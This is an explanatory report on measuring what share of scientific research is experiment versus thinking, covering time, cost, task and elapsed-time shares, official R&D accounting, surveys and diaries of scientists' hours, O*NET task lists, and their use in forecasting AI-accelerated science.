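# How much of scientific research is experiment: measures by field and their use in forecasting

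## What is being measured, and in what units

Research consists partly of thinking, which includes reading, calculating and writing, and partly of obtaining new observations, for example by growing cells, firing particle beams, pointing telescopes or interviewing households. No statistical agency publishes how research effort divides between the two, or how that division varies by field. Economists, sociologists of science and, more recently, forecasters of AI progress have had to infer it from surveys of working hours, lists of research tasks, spending accounts, and periods when laboratories were closed.

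These measures help estimate how much research would still have to wait for experiments or observations if thinking took very little time or money. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, considers a version of this problem. It assumes that AI becomes better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly every scientific task a computer can carry out. It argues that physical access would then be part of what limits science: accelerators have finite beam time, telescopes have limited schedules, and a model cannot use a measurement nobody has made, however well it reasons.

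How much this matters depends on the field. In pure mathematics, a computer can both generate conjectures and check them. DeBardeleben cites a collection of 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, after giving an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems; the work required no experiments. Drug discovery is at the other extreme. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a model of human effort in AI-assisted work, points out that even if an AI designed the perfect drug in seconds, clinical trials would still take years. Materials science falls between the two. Programs can now predict millions of new crystal structures, but according to *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), verifying them takes heavy computation and laboratory synthesis. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes the general point that adding artificial researchers speeds up only the cognitive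 part of research.

### Four ways to count effort

In this report, "experiment" means work that obtains new observations by acting on or measuring the world, including setting up and running the apparatus. "Effort" has no single unit, and experiment's share of research can mean any of four fractions. Writers on the subject often switch between them.

The time share is the fraction of researchers' working hours spent on an activity. For experiment, the narrowest version counts only bench time, the hours a person spends physically preparing, running or tending experiments.

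The cost share of an input or activity, such as mice, wages or experiment, is the fraction of research spending that goes to it. The labor share of research spending is the cost share of wages, benefits and other pay, whatever the staff are doing. The non-labor share covers everything else, such as equipment, materials, buildings, computing and purchased services.

A task share is the number of research tasks of a given kind divided by the total number of research tasks listed. Each task counts equally, regardless of how much time or money it takes.

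The elapsed-time share is the fraction of a project's calendar duration spent waiting for experiments to finish. This measure comes closest to answering the opening question, but there is little evidence on it. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) divides a project into nine stages, from knowledge synthesis to publication, and classes only one, experiment execution, as physical. Eight senior biomedical researchers estimated how long each stage had taken in a project they had led to publication in a high-impact journal. The average project took 72 months, with 73 percent of that time spent on the stages classed as cognitive, which leaves about 27 percent for running experiments. However, the "cognitive" stages include ethics approval and peer review, when a project is mostly waiting for other people.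 The sample is also small and selective, since it consists of eight researchers' recollections of successful projects.

### One project, four answers

An invented example shows how far the shares can differ. A lab head, a postdoc and a student spend one year on a biology project that ends in a six-week mouse study. Together they work 4,000 hours: 1,600 on experiments, 400 designing them, 800 analyzing data, 200 on computer simulations, and 1,000 reading, writing and meeting. The lab head works 300 of these hours, none of them on experiments. The postdoc works 1,900 hours, including 700 on experiments, and the student works 1,800, including 900 on experiments.

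The project costs $250,000. At $100 an hour for the lab head, $40 for the postdoc and $20 for the student, pay comes to $142,000, including $46,000 for hours spent on experiments. Reagents cost $40,000, the mice and their housing $20,000, and fees for a shared microscope $19,000. The remaining $29,000 is the project's share of building and administration costs. The experimental hours, reagents, mice and microscope together cost $125,000.

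The project goes through all nine stages that Hebenstreit and colleagues list, including ethics approval for the mice. Experiments hold up the project twice, first for seven weeks of cell experiments whose results the team needs to plan the mouse study, and then for the six weeks of the mouse study itself. The other bench work causes no delay because it runs alongside analysis and writing.

| Share of experiment | Calculation | Result |
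|---|---|---|
| Time share | 1,600 of 4,000 hours | 40% |
| Cost share | $125,000 of $250,000 | 50% |
| Task share | 1 of 9 stages | 11% |
| Elapsed-time share | 13 of 52 weeks | 25% |

Of these measures, the task share is the most sensitive to how finely the list divides the work. Hebenstreit and colleagues describe experiment execution as preparation, execution, documentation, troubleshooting, material management and equipment maintenance. If those six were listed separately and the other eight stages stayed whole, the task share would rise from 11 to 43 percent without any change in the work.

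The cost share can also be defined more narrowly. Purchases for experiments, excluding pay, make up 32 percent of the budget. The non-labor share, which also includes the building, is 43 percent.

If all the thinking took no time, the elapsed-time share implies that the project would shrink from 52 weeks to 13, a fourfold speedup. The task share implies a ninefold speedup, and the cost share only a twofold one. The fourfold figure is too high, because bench work that used to overlap with the analysis would now determine how long the project takes. Two people working 40-hour weeks need 20 weeks to do 1,600 hours of bench work, so the project would run at most 2.6 times as fast unless the lab added people or robots.

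### Where experiment begins and ends

Each of these figures also depends on what counts as experiment, and several common activities sit close to the line.

Designing an experiment yields no observation, so by the definition above it counts as thinking. Counting its 400 hours as experiment would raise the project's time share from 40 to 50 percent. Analysis is also excluded, because it starts once the observations exist. Counting its 800 hours instead would raise the share to 60 percent. The 1,600 hours of bench time still include a good deal of thought. DeBardeleben notes that people running an experiment constantly judge whether the instrument is behaving normally, whether a specimen is representative and whether an anomaly deserves attention. Nobody can log that judgment separately from the handling of the apparatus, so it counts as bench time.

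An incubation takes calendar time but almost no labor, so it adds to the time share only while somebody tends it. If the postdoc and student spent 300 of their 1,600 experimental hours reading papers next to a running machine, those hours should count as reading, and the time share would fall to 32.5 percent. The elapsed-time share, however, includes the waiting. If hands-on work fills only one of the mouse study's six weeks, leaving out the other five would wrongly lower that share from 25 percent to 15.

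A computer simulation can be very informative, but it works out the consequences of assumptions, and its predictions rest on parameters and validation data that somebody had to obtain from the world. This report therefore lists running computations separately. In the mouse project, counting 200 hours of simulation as experiment would add only five percentage points. In much of computer science, the experimental share depends almost entirely on whether computation counts. In *VibeTraining-Bench*, Peng, Ren and colleagues (2026) gave AI research agents eight graphics processors and 16 to 24 hours to improve a small language model. The agents revised the training data or the training code, trained the model, received a score on validation problems and tried again. Such a project is a series of experiments if training runs count, but includes none if the definition excludes computation.

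The definition of experiment used here includes measurement, so astronomical observation counts even though astronomers cannot act on a star. If an astronomer spends 100 of 2,000 working hours preparing and making observations, the time share of experiment is 5 percent. It would be zero under a definition that required intervention. If the telescope nights cost $150,000 and the rest of the project costs another $150,000, the cost share is 50 percent.

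Field surveys count for the same reason. An economist who spends 600 of 2,000 hours interviewing farmers has a time share of 30 percent, which would drop to zero if experiment required manipulation. A colleague who downloads a government survey has a time share of zero under either definition, although many interviewers spent many hours collecting the data.

### What official statistics count

Official figures on research spending follow the *Frascati Manual 2015*, a rulebook for statisticians published by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries. The manual splits research and development (R&D) into three types. Basic research is "experimental or theoretical work undertaken primarily to acquire new knowledge", without a particular application in view. Applied research also seeks new knowledge but aims at a specific practical objective. Experimental development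 draws on existing knowledge, and adds to it, to create or improve products or processes.

The OECD sorts projects mainly by the expected use of their results, not by method, so its "experimental development" category is not a count of experiments. A chemist who studies a class of polymerization reactions under various conditions is doing basic research, quite possibly through lab experiments. A telecommunications authority that works out a method for auctioning the radio spectrum is doing experimental development, and so are historians who turn earlier findings into a prototype museum exhibit. Basic research is no better as a proxy for theory, since its definition includes both experimental and theoretical work. The OECD's draft guidance *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025) also warns that people often equate the "development" in software development with the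 D in R&D, although much commercial programming is not R&D.

The manual also excludes some of the observational work described above from R&D totals. It classes astronomical observations and routine geological and meteorological surveying as general-purpose data collection, which does not count as R&D. Data that researchers collect solely or primarily for R&D do count, and the OECD's example is the output of a detector in a particle-scattering experiment at CERN, the European physics laboratory. A study of long-term unemployment based on the regular labor force survey may be R&D, but the cost of running the survey is not. R&D spending figures for economics and astronomy can therefore omit much of the cost of obtaining the observations. The rules for clinical trials are more inclusive. The first three phases count by convention, and trials after a drug's approval count only if they bring a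 further scientific or technological advance.

The OECD divides R&D spending into labor costs, other current costs and capital expenditure. Labor costs are the pay and benefits of employed R&D staff. Other current costs include chemicals, laboratory animals, rented equipment, overheads and outside personnel. Capital expenditure covers land, buildings, machinery, and software or other assets that last longer than a year. None of these categories isolates spending on experiments, since a postdoc's salary counts as labor whether the postdoc is dissecting mice or writing a paper.

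Minor accounting rules can change the shares a lot. In the mouse project, the labor share is 57 percent if the lab employs the student. If the student receives a stipend and is not an employee, that $36,000 counts as other current costs under the manual, and the labor share drops to 42 percent.

How the microscope is counted matters even more. Suppose the lab had bought one for $400,000 and kept it for this project, instead of paying fees. The OECD rules record the whole price in the year of purchase and exclude depreciation, so the cost share of experiment would be 80 percent that year. The next year, with the same work and no new purchase, it would be 46 percent. According to *Business Enterprise Research and Development*, from the US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, the domestic total in the US survey of business R&D includes depreciation and omits capital spending,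 and the agency has to adjust it before comparing it with other countries. If the microscope were written off over ten years, that method would give a share of 54 percent in each of those years.

### Average shares and the next experiment

All four shares are averages that describe how researchers now divide their hours, money, tasks or weeks. A forecaster usually needs a marginal quantity, such as how much more researchers would learn from one more experiment, or from one more hour of thought, with everything else unchanged. This can differ greatly between labs with the same average share. Suppose two labs both spend 40 percent of their hours on experiments. One has a freezer full of unanalyzed samples, so another mouse study would add little. The other has learned all it can from its data and is waiting to use the microscope, so another experiment would add more.

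Averages also shift once one part of the work speeds up. Hebenstreit and colleagues model a project's duration as

total time = compressible time ÷ acceleration factor + non-compressible time

and apply this to a 36-month biomedical project. Cognitive work takes 24 months, physical work that automation could speed up takes 9, and biological processes such as tumor growth take a fixed 3. If AI makes the cognitive work 100 times faster and the compressible physical work 25 times faster, the project takes 3.6 months. The fixed 3 months have gone from 8 percent of the duration to 83 percent. Saving one of those months would have shortened the original project by 3 percent; it shortens the accelerated one by 28 percent. Nearly all of the eight researchers thought these acceleration factors too high for designing and running experiments. Lower factors would weaken the effect without reversing it,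 so long as the rest of the work speeds up and the biology does not.

People often estimate an input's marginal effect from its share of costs. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) set the weight of cognitive labor in their formula for research progress at 0.7 because labor takes about 70 percent of R&D spending. The rationale is that if laboratories divide their budgets well, the last dollar spent on wages buys as much progress as the last dollar spent on equipment, so the shares indicate how output responds to small changes in either. This rationale does not extend to a vast increase in thinking. Labor also includes work other than thinking, and MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that cognitive labor and human labor are different things. In the mouse project, pay is 57 percent of the budget, but pay for hours not spent on experiments is only 38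 percent.

If thinking took much less time and effort, people would also run different experiments. DeBardeleben argues that when a system can generate thousands of defensible designs, the pressing problem is choosing the most valuable real-world test to run next. A validated simulation can rule out many candidates before they reach a facility, which makes the remaining facility time more valuable. It could equally reduce how much of that time a given discovery needs. The 13 weeks of waiting in the mouse project are fixed only for the studies the team chose. A better-informed team might have skipped the cell experiments or found the answer in an earlier mouse study.

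## Surveys and time records of how scientists spend their hours

The most direct way to measure how much of their time scientists spend on experiments is to visit them unannounced and record what they are doing. Researchers at the Case Institute of Technology in Cleveland did this with chemists in the late 1950s. Later studies have mostly asked professors to estimate how they divide their week. These surveys cover more people and more fields, but nearly all of them count both microscope work and reading as "research".

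### Observing chemists at random moments

The US National Science Foundation had asked the Case group how to improve the circulation of scientific information, and the group was not interested in experiments as such. Halbert and Ackoff (1959), in *An Operations Research Study of the Dissemination of Scientific Information*, reasoned that better communication should leave scientists more time for research, so they first had to find out how scientists spent their time. Observation was so expensive that their budget covered only one discipline. They chose chemistry, partly because it was the largest scientific profession in the country, with about 80,000 members.

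The researchers drew a random sample of chemists from US metropolitan areas and trained observers, most of whom were chemists in the same work group. The observers checked on each chemist at two random moments a day for nine consecutive days and noted what the chemist was doing. If chemists are using equipment in 23 of 100 observations, equipment use takes up roughly 23 percent of their day. This method doesn't rely on anyone's memory or estimates, but chemists who see the observer coming can still try to look busy.

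The whole project collected about 25,000 observations of some 1,500 chemists. The percentages published in 1959 are preliminary and are based on about 18,000 observations in industrial companies. Each range runs from the lowest work-group figure to the highest.

| Activity | Average share of time | Range across groups |
|---|---|---|
| Communicating about science | 33.4% | 15.7% to 61.4% |
| Using equipment | 23.4% | 0% to 70.1% |
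| Communicating about business | 10.4% | 0.8% to 40.0% |
| Personal and social activities | 9.8% | 0% to 33.6% |
| Treating data | 6.4% | 0% to 31.6% |
| Setting up equipment | 6.2% | 0% to 25.9% |
| Thinking or planning alone | 6.0% | 0% to 25.6% |
| Anything else | 4.4% | 0% to 13.6% |

Setting up and using equipment took 29.6 percent of the chemists' time. Halbert and Ackoff noted that adding the treatment of data raised this to 36 percent, still less than the 44 percent spent on scientific and business communication. These are shares of the whole working day, about a quarter of which went to business, personal and miscellaneous matters. Equipment work took 39 percent of the scientific hours alone.

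If discussion, reading, planning and data treatment had taken no time, and business and breaks had still taken a quarter of the day, the chemists could have done about 2.5 times as much bench work. This estimate counts only hands-on labor, not any waiting for reactions to finish.

The 6 percent for thinking or planning alone leaves out thinking done during other activities, because an observer could record thinking only when a chemist was doing nothing else visible. A chemist who worked out the next step while adjusting an apparatus was counted as using equipment, and two colleagues arguing over a result were counted as communicating. Much of the scientific communication was probably also thinking. General discussion alone took up 10.3 percent of the chemists' time, compared with 4.9 percent for published writing of every kind.

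Averages for a whole profession are also a poor guide to a particular lab. Equipment use ranged from none to 70 percent, though part of that range is due to chance. Halbert and Ackoff split each group's nine days into two halves, so a figure for the smallest group, which had five chemists, rests on only about 45 observations. The overall average of 23.4 percent is much more precise. It would be accurate to within about 0.6 percentage points if all 18,000 observations were independent, but the true margin is wider because chemists in the same group tended to do the same things at the same time.

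The percentages cover only chemists whom the observer could find. Anyone in a library or visiting another site was recorded as "out of area", which probably makes the share of equipment work somewhat too high. Technicians appear in the data only as people the chemists talked to, so their bench hours are missing, which lowers the share.

One of the research group's analyses bears on how scientists would use time they saved. Groups of chemists that spent more time than average on scientific communication had less time for everything else, but their equipment use fell by more than its proportionate share. In groups that spent less time communicating, equipment use rose by more than its proportionate share. Chemists freed from some of their reading and talking might therefore have spent the time at the bench. But the groups compared had different work to do, and Halbert and Ackoff found no strong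 relationships between activities overall.

The Case researchers later included physicists. In *The Dissemination and Use of Recorded Scientific Information* (1963), Martin and Ackoff described two field studies of about 2,200 chemists and physicists, again focused mainly on communication. In *The Use of Random Alarm Devices in Studying Scientists' Reading Behavior* (1962), Martin had scientists carry a device that sounded at random moments to signal an observation. Because scientists carried the alarm with them, the method could record reading in a library that a colleague on rounds would miss. The same device would suit a study of experiments, for instance in a discipline where people move between an office, a shared instrument and a field site.

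### Large surveys and the category "research"

For *New Facts and Data about Professors and their Research* (2023), Myers, Tham and colleagues emailed about 131,000 professors at 158 of the most research-intensive US institutions between October 2022 and March 2023 and received 4,357 usable responses, a rate of 3.3 percent. The professors expected to work 49 hours a week on average and to spend 37 percent of that time, or about 18 hours, on research. Teaching took 27 percent, administration 16 percent, fundraising 9 percent, clinical work 4 percent, and other duties the rest.

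Respondents forecast how they would spend an average week over the next five years, which smooths out unusual academic terms but means that nobody reported hours actually worked. The research category also explicitly includes supervising others, so a biologist who does no bench work but spends ten hours a week discussing students' experiments would report the same research time as one who spends ten hours at the bench.

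With so low a response rate, the professors who answered may differ from those who did not. Myers and colleagues compared the two groups and found similar publication and grant records, but professors in medicine and health were underrepresented, making up 28 percent of respondents and 44 percent of nonrespondents. The team also checked many of the reported salaries against public records and found a correlation of 0.75, but it had no such records for hours.

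Van Rossem (2018), in *The Times of the Faculty*, reported on a June 2010 survey of 1,195 senior researchers, both postdocs and professors, at the five universities of Flanders, Belgium. Respondents stated how many hours they spent on research, education, service and administration in an average week. Differences between ranks were much larger than those between fields.

| Group | Hours worked per week | Research hours | Research share |
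|---|---|---|---|
| Senior full professors | 57.7 | 20.5 | 36% |
| Lecturers | 51.2 | 20.0 | 39% |
| Postdocs | 46.8 | 31.4 | 67% |
| Natural sciences | 49.2 | 27.4 | 56% |
| Applied sciences | 49.2 | 26.4 | 54% |
| Life sciences | 51.9 | 26.1 | 50% |
| Social sciences | 50.7 | 24.2 | 48% |
| Humanities | 51.3 | 23.4 | 46% |

Researchers in the natural sciences spent only four more hours a week on research than those in the humanities, and the gap was no longer statistically significant once Van Rossem controlled for rank. But a chemist must spend those hours very differently from a historian. Almost all of the difference between fields is in how researchers use their research time, which the survey does not break down. Research hours therefore cannot be used to estimate experimental hours, or even to tell roughly which fields experiment more.

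Survey designers have understandable reasons to keep research as a single category. Universities and governments commission or use these surveys to find out whether teaching and administration are crowding out research, and a single category is enough for that. A question also has to make sense to everyone who receives it. "Hours spent setting up equipment" is clear to a chemist but puzzling to a mathematician, and an economist might reasonably enter the hours spent preparing a data set. Myers and colleagues say they deliberately chose breadth over depth. The alternative is the approach taken by the Case group, whose budget ran out after one discipline.

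Myers and colleagues asked professors whether their research aims more to generate hypotheses or to test them, on a scale from 0 to 10. The average was 4.7. The score doesn't measure how much research is experimental, because an economist can test a hypothesis with existing government data, and a biologist may run an exploratory experiment to find one.

A more promising indicator of field differences comes from a later analysis of the same survey. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, used questions about how much salary professors would give up in return for more research money or fewer administrative duties. The median professor would pay 10 cents for an extra dollar of research funding and $68 to be rid of an hour of administration. From such answers the economists estimated a production function for each researcher:

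output = productivity × funding^γ × research time^(1 − γ)

The exponent γ gives the weight of funding relative to the professor's own time. At γ = 0.6, one percent more funding raises output by 0.6 percent, and one percent more research time raises it by 0.4 percent. The average γ was highest in chemistry and engineering and lowest in the social sciences, including economics.

This ordering is consistent with chemists depending more on laboratories. However, funding also pays for students, postdocs and computing, whether or not they are used for experiments. An economist who hires five research assistants to clean data has a funding-intensive project with no experiments. The estimates also rest on hypothetical trades, and they varied widely between researchers in the same field. At most, they rank fields by how much research depends on things other than the professor's own hours.

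### Proposals, permits and paperwork

Surveys differ even in what they count as research. The Federal Demonstration Partnership, an association of US federal agencies and the institutions they fund, has surveyed principal investigators, the scientists who lead funded projects, about the burden of administration. *2012 Faculty Workload Survey* (Schneider, Ness and colleagues, 2014) reports answers from 13,453 of them, a response rate of 26 percent. The investigators estimated that 57.7 percent of their research time on federal projects went to active research, 15.4 percent to writing proposals, 19.3 percent to administration before and after an award, and 7.6 percent to reports. A 2005 survey of 6,295 investigators produced very similar results.

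These percentages are shares of research time that includes proposal writing, whereas Myers and colleagues count fundraising separately. A professor who spends six hours a week on a study and two writing the next proposal has an active research share of 75 percent in the federal survey, but reports six hours of research in the professors' survey. Multiplying the research hours from the professors' survey by the federal active share would therefore subtract the proposal time twice.

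Some proposal writing is research. Myers (2024), in *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests*, cites a survey in which scientists said that 38 percent of their time on proposals contributed directly to their scholarship. The 2,640 professors he analyzed, all of whom expected to raise funds, planned on 19.5 hours of research and 7 hours of fundraising a week. If the 38 percent applied to them, their fundraising hours would include another 2.7 hours of scholarly work. Myers also found that professors who planned more fundraising did not plan significantly less research, once he allowed for expected grants and other duties. More time on teaching and administration was associated with clearly less research.

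Proposal work is mostly thinking. A chemist who works out a reaction scheme for a grant application, for example, is planning an experiment. Leaving those hours out of research time makes the share spent on experiment look larger.

Some administrative work exists only because of experiments. Of the investigators who responded to Schneider and colleagues' survey, 44 percent dealt with human subjects and 25 percent with animals. Such projects need approval from a review board, and these investigators ranked the requirements as by far their most time-consuming. Proposals, reports and similar tasks took 31 percent of research time for investigators with few administrative requirements and 46 percent for those with the heaviest load. Not all of that gap comes from experiments, because the heaviest load can also include contracts and security rules. But an animal study takes up working hours long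 before anyone handles an animal, and a survey of bench time would not count those hours.

The investigators expected adequate administrative assistance to reduce the average loss only from 42 percent to about 31 percent, which would free around four hours a week.

### Diaries of a professor's day

Survey respondents have to do a difficult calculation to report their hours for an average week. An alternative is to ask only about the previous day. Ziker's *The Long, Lonely Job of Homo Academicus* describes a study at Boise State University in Idaho in which student assistants interviewed 30 faculty volunteers about everything they had done in the preceding 24 hours. The interviews took place over two weeks in April and covered 166 person-days.

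The volunteers worked 61 hours a week. On weekdays, they spent 17 percent of their working time in meetings, 13 percent on email, 3 percent on a category called primary research, and 2 percent on writing manuscripts. The primary research amounts to less than two hours across the whole week, including weekends, and may include analysis as well as experiments.

These numbers show professors doing almost no research because they sort work by what the person was doing. Ziker also sorted it by purpose, so an email to a collaborator about a broken instrument counts as email in the first scheme and research in the second. By purpose, research took up 17 percent of weekday work and 27 percent of weekend work, or about 11 hours a week. Most of those hours went to activities such as reading, writing and correspondence.

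Most survey questions don't specify which of the two schemes respondents should use. A professor who spends an hour in a lab meeting can accurately enter it as research, supervision or administration. Van Rossem raises the same problem about doctoral supervision, which some respondents may count as research and others as education. The Case observers avoided this by recording what they could see, but this split one experiment between "equipment use" and the conversation about it.

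Boise State cannot represent research universities in general. Its standard workload assigned 60 percent of faculty time to teaching, the volunteers were not a random sample, and the interviews fell in the middle of a semester. Ziker says he does most of his own research and writing during breaks. The season could matter even more for experimental scientists, since two weeks in April would miss any fieldwork or scheduled run at a large facility that falls in the summer.

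The professors in Boise and those in the national survey differ too much to attribute the gap between 11 and 18 research hours to exaggeration. Testing for exaggeration would require using both methods on the same people. Van Rossem cites earlier comparisons of reported and recorded working hours that found no systematic bias, with errors mainly among people reporting extreme hours.

Rounding is a smaller fault and easier to see. Many respondents to the Flemish survey clearly rounded their answers, which cluster at multiples of five. That survey calculated total hours by adding four estimates, so rounding each one up also raised the total. Myers and colleagues asked for total hours first and then for percentages that had to sum to 100. Rounding those percentages could shift time between activities but not increase the total.

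### Polls that divide research itself

A few small polls do ask how scientists divide their research time. A neuroscientist at Duke University came across a claim in old lecture notes that neuroscientists spend more time on data analysis than on anything else, and realized that there was no evidence for it. Pearson Lab's *Time allocation in neuroscience research* reports the one-question poll that followed, in which about 95 people divided their research time among designing experiments, piloting them, collecting data, analyzing data, writing up results and going through peer review.

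The median share of research time was 26 percent for analysis and 24 percent for data collection. The poll had few respondents, and these two activities varied more between people than any of the others, so the two-point gap does not establish which is larger. The poll suggests that a typical respondent spent roughly a quarter of their research time collecting data. Piloting also produces observations, so the total share of time spent on experiment would be somewhat higher.

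People who spent a larger share of their time on data collection or analysis tended to spend a smaller share on designing experiments. Pearson Lab suggests that careful design saves work later, but warns that the pattern may be spurious. If the explanation is right, thinking can replace some experiments as well as help plan them. The poll did not ask about subfields, though its author suspected that brain imaging takes less time for data collection and more for analysis than molecular neuroscience does. Neuroscience may therefore be too broad a field to have a meaningful average.

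The neuroscientists spent a quarter of their research time collecting data, while the Case observers recorded chemists spending 30 percent of their whole day on equipment work. The comparable figure for the chemists, which leaves out business and breaks, is 39 percent. Part of the remaining difference could come from the subject, the decades between the studies or the method. Computers alone have changed the balance between equipment work and data treatment. The chemists spent only 6.4 percent of their day treating data, about a fifth of the time they spent on equipment.

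Grimwade's *A Week in a Scientist's Life* reports a poll of readers of *The Scientist*, a magazine for life scientists. The 347 respondents worked 52 hours a week and spent more than half of that time on experiments, writing and reading combined. Fifty-five percent said they spent less time doing experiments than five years earlier, and 37 percent said they spent more time planning them.

These answers could reflect scientists' career stages rather than a move away from the bench across the profession. Scientists commonly start out doing experiments and later supervise them. If new students replace each cohort that moves from the bench to the office, most established scientists will report doing less bench work in every such poll, even if the field as a whole does as much experimental work as before. Grimwade wondered whether graduate students were making up the difference. A poll of individuals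 cannot show this unless it includes the students and follows them over time.

These polls also don't show how AI has changed the division of time. Even the large survey of professors is of little help, because its respondents were forecasting the next five years just as ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. If nothing else changed, faster analysis would raise the share of time spent on experiment, much as faster thinking raised the share spent on tumor growth in the biomedical project described earlier. For a neuroscientist whose week matches the two medians, cutting analysis to a tenth of its current time would shorten the research week and raise data collection from 24 to 31 percent of it, even though the number of experiments stayed the same.

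In late 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, which seemed to measure how AI changes the way scientists divide their time. The paper described the introduction of an AI tool at the research laboratory of a large US company. It compared how much of their working time the company's materials scientists spent generating ideas, judging candidate materials and running experiments before and after they had the tool. Economists and journalists discussed the paper widely.

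In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT stated that it had no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the paper's data, or in the research itself. It asked for the paper to be withdrawn from public circulation and said that the author was no longer at MIT. It did not publish the review's findings, citing student privacy. Older articles about AI and science still contain the paper's percentages, but these are not evidence of how materials scientists divide their time or of how AI affects it.

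### From the professor's week to the lab's

Even a survey that accurately recorded professors' exact bench hours would give the wrong time share for research as a whole, because professors are a minority of researchers and an unusual one. In Flanders in 2010, according to Van Rossem, universities employed the equivalent of about 2,600 full-time faculty members and 11,100 other scientific staff, most of them doctoral students. The survey covered faculty and postdocs but not doctoral students. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that their focus on professors leaves out the staff scientists who work in many US universities. It also leaves out companies, which employ 37 percent of American scientists and engineers with doctorates, according to figures the paper cites.

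A lab's time share of experiment is its members' total experimental hours divided by their total research hours. An invented lab with a head, two postdocs, three doctoral students and a technician shows how much counting every member this way changes the result. The head and postdocs have roughly the research hours that their counterparts reported in Flanders. The other members' research hours and everyone's experimental hours are assumptions.

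| Role | People | Research hours per week, all together | Hours on experiments | Time share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab head | 1 | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Postdocs | 2 | 62 | 24 | 39% |
| Doctoral students | 3 | 120 | 60 | 50% |
| Technician | 1 | 38 | 30 | 79% |
| Whole lab | 7 | 240 | 115 | 48% |

A survey of lab heads would report a time share of 5 percent, when the lab's is 48 percent. Adding the postdocs, as the Flemish survey did, raises the result to only 30 percent. A survey of all seven people would still give only 44 percent if it averaged their individual percentages, because that gives the head's 20 hours the same weight as a student's 40.

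The errors are also largest where surveys collect the least information. Doubling the head's time on experiments to two hours would raise the lab's experimental share by less than half a percentage point, while increasing each student's from 20 hours to 24 would raise it by five points. A rough estimate from students would therefore be more useful than a precise one from professors.

Two fields whose labs differ can look alike in a survey of professors simply because their teams are different sizes. In a second lab, with only a head and one student working the same hours as in the table, the head also spends 5 percent of their time on experiments, but the lab as a whole spends 35 percent. A comparison of, say, economics and molecular biology based on professors' answers would miss this difference even if the survey asked the right question about experiments.

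Forecasts of what cheaper thinking would do also depend on whether one weights people by hours or by pay. At the wages used earlier for the mouse project, and $30 an hour for the technician, experiments account for 48 percent of this lab's research hours but only 39 percent of the pay for those hours, because the people who think for most of the day are paid more per hour than those at the bench. If AI took over the thinking, the lab would save a larger fraction of its payroll than of its working time.

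## Task lists and authorship statements as counts of experimental work

Surveys of working hours seldom separate bench work from reading. Government lists of the tasks in each occupation do, and so do the statements many journals publish about each author's contribution to a paper. Both kinds of record cover many fields, but they count tasks and people, not hours or money.

### How O*NET describes a job

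The best-known task list is the Occupational Information Network (O*NET), a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor that profiles about 900 occupations. Its sources include people who do the jobs, occupational experts, O*NET's own analysts, job advertisements and machine-learning tools. Its *Task Statements* file has 18,796 entries, or about 20 per occupation.

Each O*NET task has ratings for importance, relevance and frequency. A task is "core" if at least 67 percent of respondents consider it relevant to their job and its importance averages at least 3 out of 5. All other tasks are "supplemental". The website converts importance to a scale from 0 to 100, on which a 3 becomes 50.

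None of the ratings, including frequency, measures how long a task takes. A ten-minute safety check every working day takes about three and a half hours a month, while a single monthly session at an electron microscope can take eight hours. The safety check would still have a higher frequency rating, and quite possibly a higher importance rating.

### Fourteen tasks of a medical scientist

In 2025 Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett used O*NET to dispute the common expectation that AI would automate scientific research before the rest of the economy. Their article, *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, was published by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. It argues that research jobs require much more than abstract reasoning, by which they meant purely linguistic, logical or mathematical ability, including coding, writing reports and proving theorems.

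Erdil and Barnett guessed which of O*NET's 14 tasks for medical scientists a system could do by abstract reasoning alone. The table gives a shortened version of each task and Erdil and Barnett's answer. The last column is a separate recount that sorts the tasks they answered "no" to by whether the work needs a person's hands.

| Task | Importance | Reasoning alone? | Recount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling toxic materials safely | 92 | No | Hands-on |
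| Evaluating the effects of drugs, gases and microorganisms | 91 | No | Mixed |
| Planning and directing studies of disease | 87 | No | Planning |
| Preparing and analyzing tissue and cell samples | 87 | No | Hands-on |
| Standardizing drug doses and manufacturing procedures | 82 | Yes | |
| Developing methods and instruments, presenting findings | 78 | No | Mixed |
| Teaching medicine and laboratory procedures | 78 | Yes | |
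| Studying animal and human health | 77 | No | Mixed |
| Writing journal articles | 75 | Yes | |
| Writing grant applications | 75 | Yes | |
| Investigating the causes and spread of disease | 73 | No | Mixed |
| Using equipment such as electron microscopes | 70 | No | Hands-on |
| Conferring with others on health standards | 67 | Yes | |
| Advising physicians, educators and others | 60 | Yes | |

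Reasoning alone was enough for 6 of the 14 tasks, or 43 percent. Erdil and Barnett stressed that only one of the five most important tasks was among these six. Weighting the tasks by importance lowers the share only slightly, to 40 percent (437 of 1,092 points).

The other 60 percent includes work that is not experiment. Only three tasks plainly require hands-on work, and they have 249 points, or 23 percent of the total. Planning and directing studies counts as thinking by the definition used here, but it failed the test because it also requires coordinating with other people and understanding a long project. Four of the "no" tasks, with another 29 percent of the points, describe whole programs of research that may or may not involve hands-on work. Investigating how a disease spreads, for example, can mean collecting blood samples or reading hospital records.

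Weighted by importance, experiment's share of the tasks is therefore between 23 percent, if the four mixed tasks involve no experiments, and 52 percent, if they involve only experiments. O*NET's wording is too vague to narrow the range. Some of the tasks that passed the reasoning test may also need a laboratory, since someone has to test a drug before its dose can be standardized, and teaching a laboratory procedure usually means demonstrating it.

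The count also depends on whether it includes supplemental tasks. O*NET's page for *Medical Scientists, Except Epidemiologists* lists eight tasks in descending order of importance, then six more, also in descending order. That order fits a list of core tasks followed by supplemental ones. If so, using electron microscopes and similar equipment is supplemental, because fewer than two-thirds of medical scientists considered it relevant to their job. Counting only the first eight tasks lowers the weighted share of abstract reasoning from 40 to 34 percent and raises the hands-on share from 23 to 27 percent.

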